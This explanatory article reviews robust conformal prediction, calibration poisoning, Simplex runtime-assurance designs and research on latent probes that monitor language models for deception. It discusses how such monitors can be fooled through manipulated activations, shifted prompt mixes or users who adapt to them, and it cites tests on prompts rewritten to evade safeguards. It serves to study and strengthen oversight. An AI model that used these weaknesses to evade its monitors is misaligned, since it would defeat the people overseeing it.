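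According to Paoletti's slides, VRCP-C also automatically resists poisoning, in which the attacker alters the calibration data. This follows from the method if the attacker changes only the calibration inputs, each by at most ε, because the worst-case score around an altered image is at least as high as the original image's score. An attacker who also alters the inputs the system receives in use could defeat this protection unless the developers double the radius they verify. The argument does not cover altered labels, but *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) offers guarantees against poisoned labels as well as poisoned inputs.

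### How conservative the certificates are

In *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) argue that verification makes prediction sets too large and takes too much computation because it protects against changes that no attacker could find in practice. This, they say, also makes some of its security claims impossible to test. They propose running each known attack algorithm on the calibration images and calibrating on the worst resulting scores.

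The coverage figures for VRCP are consistent with the complaint about size, but don't prove it. Coverage of 98.6% against one attack algorithm may mean that the sets are too large, or that the algorithm failed to find the worst change within the budget. Loose bounds probably explain part of the high coverage. Jeary and colleagues use fast verifiers whose bounds are valid but not exact, and they write that for large networks, exact verification becomes infeasible and the fast bounds become too loose to be useful.

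Carlevaro and colleagues repeated the image tests and report coverage of 90% to 91% with much smaller sets than VRCP-I: 1.7 labels against 4.5 on CIFAR-10, 4.2 against 25.1 on CIFAR-100 and 12.3 against 69.6 on TinyImageNet. But their sets are also smaller than those of the ordinary method, which averaged 35.9 labels on TinyImageNet. That can't happen with the same network and the same images, because their method only raises the threshold. The comparison is therefore not like for like and can't show how much smaller the sets would really be. They also timed VRCP at 0.14 to 0.22 seconds per image, which is too slow for some devices but not prohibitive.

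More importantly, the guarantees differ in what they cover. Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't hold against an attack missing from the list until the developers add it and recalibrate. For a pacemaker, that could mean waiting until someone has used the attack. Their charge that the claims can't be tested is also weaker than it sounds, because VRCP's bounds rest on a proof about the network that others can check without finding an attack.

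A certificate can also be made tighter while still covering unknown attacks. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) build networks whose output can't change by more than the input does, so no verifier is needed. If the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of change in the input, an attack that changes the input by at most 0.02 can change the score by at most 0.01, so the developers add 0.01 to the threshold. Massena and colleagues report smaller prediction sets than VRCP on all three image collections. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their sets had 111 labels on average and took 0.012 seconds each. They couldn't run VRCP on ImageNet, and a smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels.

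Part of the advantage comes from training the networks to be robust, whereas Jeary and colleagues used ordinary training. A manufacturer with an existing network would have to replace it. The experiments cover only classification and the measure of change used in the table above. VRCP also works for regression and for other measures, such as a limit on the change to each pixel.

Smoothing has improved too. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) record only whether each noisy copy's score passes a cut-off, which cuts the number of copies needed for CIFAR-10 from around 10,000 to about 150. Paoletti's November 2025 slides still describe VRCP as more efficient than the state of the art. It was more efficient than the smoothing methods in the 2024 comparison, but the results of Massena and colleagues contradict the claim for image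 classification.

Massena and colleagues also offer a way to avoid choosing a budget in advance. The developers keep the ordinary, smaller sets and use additional labelled data to compute a curve showing how far coverage could fall under attacks of any size. The curve holds for all budgets at once, with a chosen level of confidence. A regulator could then read off the guaranteed coverage at whatever attack size seems realistic, provided the additional data come from the same distribution as the cases in use.

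### When an optimiser chooses the input

Exchangeability can fail even without an attacker or a change in the world. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan application. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the application that would have led to acceptance, such as £2,000 more income. A plain search for this change may produce an application that the classifier is unsure about. CONFEX, a method that Aman Bilkhoo, Paoletti and others published in 2025, considers only applications whose prediction set contains just "accept".

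But the coverage guarantee is for applications drawn at random, whereas this one was found by a search. Paoletti explains in the slides that the search may leave the region where the calibration data lie. CONFEX therefore divides the calibration data into small regions with a decision tree and calculates a separate threshold for each. The search can then run as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem also used for exact verification. The guarantee now applies within each region, but still only on average. If the classifier is wrongly certain about a few applications in a region, the search may pick exactly those.

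## Safeguards while the system runs

Runtime assurance can reduce the harm when a guarantee fails. It monitors the system as it runs and hands control to a safer option when a violation seems likely. Predictive monitoring can provide the warning, but this helps only if a safe response is still possible.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed for control systems in the 1990s, is designed to let an unverified advanced controller run the system only while a simple, verified baseline controller could still keep it safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which Paoletti co-authored, adapts the design to neural controllers.

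### How Neural Simplex works

The design depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on.

1. The neural controller proposes an action.
2. A decision module works out where that action would take the system one time step later.
3. If the resulting state is recoverable, the system carries out the action. If not, the module discards the action and the baseline controller takes over.
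4. While the baseline controller is in charge, the neural controller continues to propose actions. An adaptation module simulates their effects and retrains the network, with a large penalty for any action that would have left the recoverable region.
5. Control returns to the neural controller when the system is well inside the region, or when a simulation predicts no new switch in the near future.

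The original Simplex design lacked the last two steps. It left the baseline controller in charge until someone re-enabled the advanced one.

One test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its baseline controller first brakes at the rover's maximum deceleration, a. From speed v, this stops the rover within v²/(2a), which is 0.2 metres at the top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. Phan and colleagues add a safety distance of 0.2 metres, plus one centimetre for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. At full speed, the decision module therefore switches to the baseline controller if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. Control returns once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

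Penalizing a network for its unsafe proposals during training can work better than replacing each one with a safe action, so that the network trains only on safe actions. Phan and colleagues tested both methods on a pendulum that had to stay upright. The controllers trained with penalties never proposed an unrecoverable action, while those trained only on safe actions proposed one in every one of 1,000 test runs.

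### The rover and the artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The baseline controller took over in 456 runs, for a total of 70,974 time steps, and each step produced one retraining update. They then tested the neural controller without the safeguard from 1,000 starting points.

| Neural controller | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
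|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| After 3 million more steps of initial training | 78 | 879 | 43 |
| After about 71,000 updates in Neural Simplex | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Retraining worked better than longer initial training, probably because it focused on states near the switching boundary. But the obstacles were the same in training and testing, and the retrained controller still proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 runs. The rover therefore still depends on the decision module for its safety.

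The second system was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin automatically. Its baseline controller turns the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. A state is recoverable if glucose will not fall below 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off. Phan and colleagues undertrained the neural controller to imitate one trained on a model that doesn't match the patient. On its own, this controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs.

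They then ran it inside Neural Simplex 10,000 times. The baseline controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that. In the same 1,000 tests, the retrained controller never reached an unrecoverable state, and its average reward was 2.9 times as high. They report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers and an update at every step under the baseline controller.

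The patient model was also much simpler than a real patient. It was linear and deterministic, covered only the insulin needed between meals, and gave the controller the amount of insulin under the skin, which a glucose sensor can't measure. The guarantee applies only to low glucose, because turning off the pump can't bring high glucose down.

### What still needs a proof

The proof must show that the baseline controller keeps the system safe from every recoverable state and that the decision module catches every action that would take the system out of the recoverable region. For the rover, this mostly involves braking distances. The neural controller itself doesn't need to be verified, so the rover's controller, which has 128 hidden neurons, can be retrained without a new proof. Hosseini and colleagues did verify the neural controllers themselves, but these had only a few dozen neurons,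 and retraining one would require a new proof.

The proof still relies on a model of the system and on accurate readings of its state. For the rover, the proof assumes that no obstacle sticks out more than one centimetre between neighbouring sensors. If a patient absorbs insulin faster than the model predicts, the decision module may turn the pump off too late. Phan and colleagues leave such deviations to future work.

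Some systems have no baseline controller that is easy to verify, so *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does not require that controller to be verified in advance. Two of the researchers had worked on Neural Simplex, but Paoletti was not involved in the 2021 paper.

In their design, the advanced controller proposes one command and the baseline controller extends it into a complete plan, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the plan would keep the system safe forever. If the plan is accepted, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system follows the plan it stored earlier. As long as the first plan was safe, the system always has a safe plan stored, however bad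 the two controllers are.

The decision module, the system model and the first plan must still be correct. Engineers must also justify inferring permanent safety from a finite simulation. For simulated F-16s, Mehmood and colleagues required each plan to end with all aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds.

The baseline controller for the F-16s consisted of neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

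This safeguard requires more computation during operation. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a single processor simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it would cover about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. Simulations of longer plans would miss the deadline, so the aircraft would follow their stored plans, which are safe but may not take them to their destinations.

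The two designs are more similar than they seem, because the artificial pancreas also checks recoverability by simulation, simulating what happens with the pump off until glucose starts to rise. Its baseline controller is so simple that leaving it unverified would gain little.

### Runtime assurance beside verification

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. Zheng and colleagues consider these models too large and open-ended to verify as a whole. Their agenda combines testing, verification and a Simplex layer. Paoletti is not among the 14 authors, but they cite Neural Simplex as an example of the approach.

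Instead, they would verify smaller parts, such as the safe controller and the interfaces between components. Verification would also supply the conditions that a monitor checks during operation, and testing would help set the thresholds for intervention. They stress that testing provides empirical evidence for a threshold, not a formal guarantee. The runtime layer could block or modify a single action, or transfer control altogether.

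The agenda also describes a problem that the rover's distance sensors largely avoid. A car may use a neural network to turn camera images into a list of objects and their positions. If the network misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on this list can correctly apply a verified rule and let the car drive on. The agenda reports no experiments, so it is evidence of how researchers divide the work but not of how well the combination performs.

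### From control systems to language models

Developers can't compute a recoverable region for a language model, because nobody has equations for what a user will do with its answers. But they can monitor the model for signs of harmful behaviour, which is the subject of the £300,000 Open Philanthropy project announced in October 2025.

Many existing monitors are separate models that read the text a language model produces. According to King's College London, such monitors must be large and complex to work well, which makes their decisions hard to explain. The project instead uses latent probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and may detect misbehaviour before any text appears. However, probes can make mistakes or be fooled.

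The project therefore aims to develop "Verifiably Robust Conformal Probes". These would give a range that contains the true deception score with a chosen probability, whereas an ordinary probe might give only a single score. In the Oxford slides, Paoletti adds that this guarantee should hold even when an attacker manipulates the activations. The plan builds on VRCP, Jeary and colleagues' method for attacked inputs.

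Paoletti's stated reason for the work is that lawmakers need a reliable way to detect manipulation and deception. Without one, Paoletti asks in the King's College London announcement, "how can policymakers legislate on them with confidence?" A conformal probe could give policymakers a known error rate to refer to. But that rate would apply only to prompts like those used for calibration and to the definition of deception used for the calibration labels, so a law that relied on it would have to specify both.

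In November 2025, Paoletti said the project was still in its early stages. Two papers Paoletti co-wrote in 2026 address related problems: when to ask a stronger model for help and how to maintain coverage when prompts change.

### When to call a stronger model

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) combines a latent probe with an expert model that takes a lot of compute to run. Together they identify high-stakes prompts, which may lead to unsafe interactions. The probe scores every prompt, and the system passes some on to the expert. In the main test, the probe read the activations of a language model with about 1 billion parameters, and the expert was a model with 27 billion. Unlike the baseline controller in Neural Simplex, the expert is unverified and is sometimes wrong where the probe is right.

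An earlier method by Alex McKenzie and others calls the expert for the prompts about which the probe is least certain. Pona and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the expert would improve the answer. They define the delegation value of a prompt x with correct label y as

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

which is how much more probability the expert gives to the correct label than the probe does. For example, the probe correctly rated a note about a wrist scan as low-stakes, with a 5% probability of high stakes. The expert put that probability at almost 100%. The delegation value was −0.95, so calling the expert would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The uncertainty method would have made the call.

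The correct label is unknown while the system runs, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict the delegation value from the same activations. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the system calls the expert and uses its score. Developers can either limit the share of prompts that go to the expert and choose the threshold with the best measured performance, or require a minimum accuracy and choose the threshold with the fewest calls.

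In both cases, a statistical test on held-out labelled prompts checks whether a candidate threshold meets the chosen limit. Candidates are tested in a fixed order until one fails. In the experiments, this kept the probability of certifying any threshold that doesn't meet the limit to at most 10%.

With a budget for delegating 35% of prompts, the method beat the uncertainty method by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random high-stakes prompt scores higher than a random low-stakes one. Ranking batches of prompts by predicted delegation value, without a calibrated threshold, gained 3.8 and 2.8 points, so nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing better prompts to delegate. Calibration adds the guarantee and allows a decision on each prompt as it arrives. With a weak expert that was worse than the probe on average, the method stopped delegating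 at about 35% of prompts even when the budget allowed more.

The guarantee assumes that all prompts, in calibration and in use, are drawn independently from the same distribution. Successive messages from one user are not independent, and the mix of users can change. Use of the strong expert varied by dataset. With a 20% budget, the system sent it 31.8% of prompts about online harm but only 7.5% of prompts about the use of software tools. If the mix of users changed so that all traffic resembled the online-harm prompts, the system would exceed its budget by more than half.

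Developers can always meet a limit on calls by making none. But even the best combination of probe and expert may fall short of a minimum accuracy, or there may be too little data to confirm that it meets the minimum. In either case, the method returns no policy. With a target of 80% accuracy, it returned a policy in only 66% of 500 trials. Each test had about 555 prompts available. With that many, a threshold passes only if its observed accuracy is at least about 82%, by a binomial calculation that Pona and colleagues don't give.

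The strict statistical test makes a policy less likely to miss its accuracy target on new data. When Pona and colleagues instead accepted any threshold with an observed accuracy of 80%, they got a policy in 99.2% of trials, but it missed the target on new data in 43.6%. With the test, the policy missed the target in 5.6% of trials, but it called the expert on 45.2% of prompts instead of 20.8%.

Accuracy may also be the wrong target once the system is in use. The test data contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes prompts. If high-stakes prompts were rare in use, a monitor could meet an accuracy target while missing all of them. The general method lets developers choose a different measure of loss, such as one that counts missed high-stakes prompts more heavily.

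### When the prompts change

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (August 2026), Skalse, Pona and colleagues dropped the assumption of a fixed distribution. They credit the grant for Verifiably Robust Conformal Probes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Online conformal methods adjust their prediction sets as data arrive, usually after seeing the correct answer to each case. A safety monitor rarely gets this feedback, because nobody checks the prompts it handles alone. Skalse and colleagues therefore let the monitor either output a prediction set or request the correct label for each prompt, but not both. It requests labels at random, on average for one prompt in T^(1/3), where T is the total number of prompts, or about 5.4% of prompts when T is 6,404.

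Each label reveals which of several candidate thresholds would have produced a set containing the correct answer. The algorithm gives those thresholds a reward, which is higher for stricter ones because they produce smaller sets. For later prompts, it picks thresholds at random but favours those with the highest estimated rewards. The expected coverage over the whole stream is at least

β − (2√(ln k) + 1) / T^(1/3),

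where β is a level the developers choose and k is the number of candidate thresholds. Prompts for which the monitor asks for the label count as failures.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method with a classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 classes of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts but 59.1% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. On the rewritten prompts, with β at 75% and 64 thresholds, coverage was 72.1%, and the sets contained about three of the 14 labels on average. An older method that is given every correct label produced somewhat smaller sets at similar coverage.

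The guarantee is much weaker than this result. For 6,404 prompts and 64 thresholds, the formula guarantees coverage of only about 48%. The stream would need about a million prompts to bring the guaranteed level within five points of β. Coverage is also an average over the whole stream, so it may be poor for a while after a new kind of prompt appears.

Unlike Calibrate-Then-Delegate, the method doesn't need prompts to be independent or come from one distribution. But it assumes the sequence of prompts is fixed in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover users who adapt to the monitor's decisions. The classifier in the test read prompts instead of a language model's activations, so the results don't show how well latent probes would do. Developers would also have to decide how to handle a prompt whose set contains both "safe" and a class of risk.
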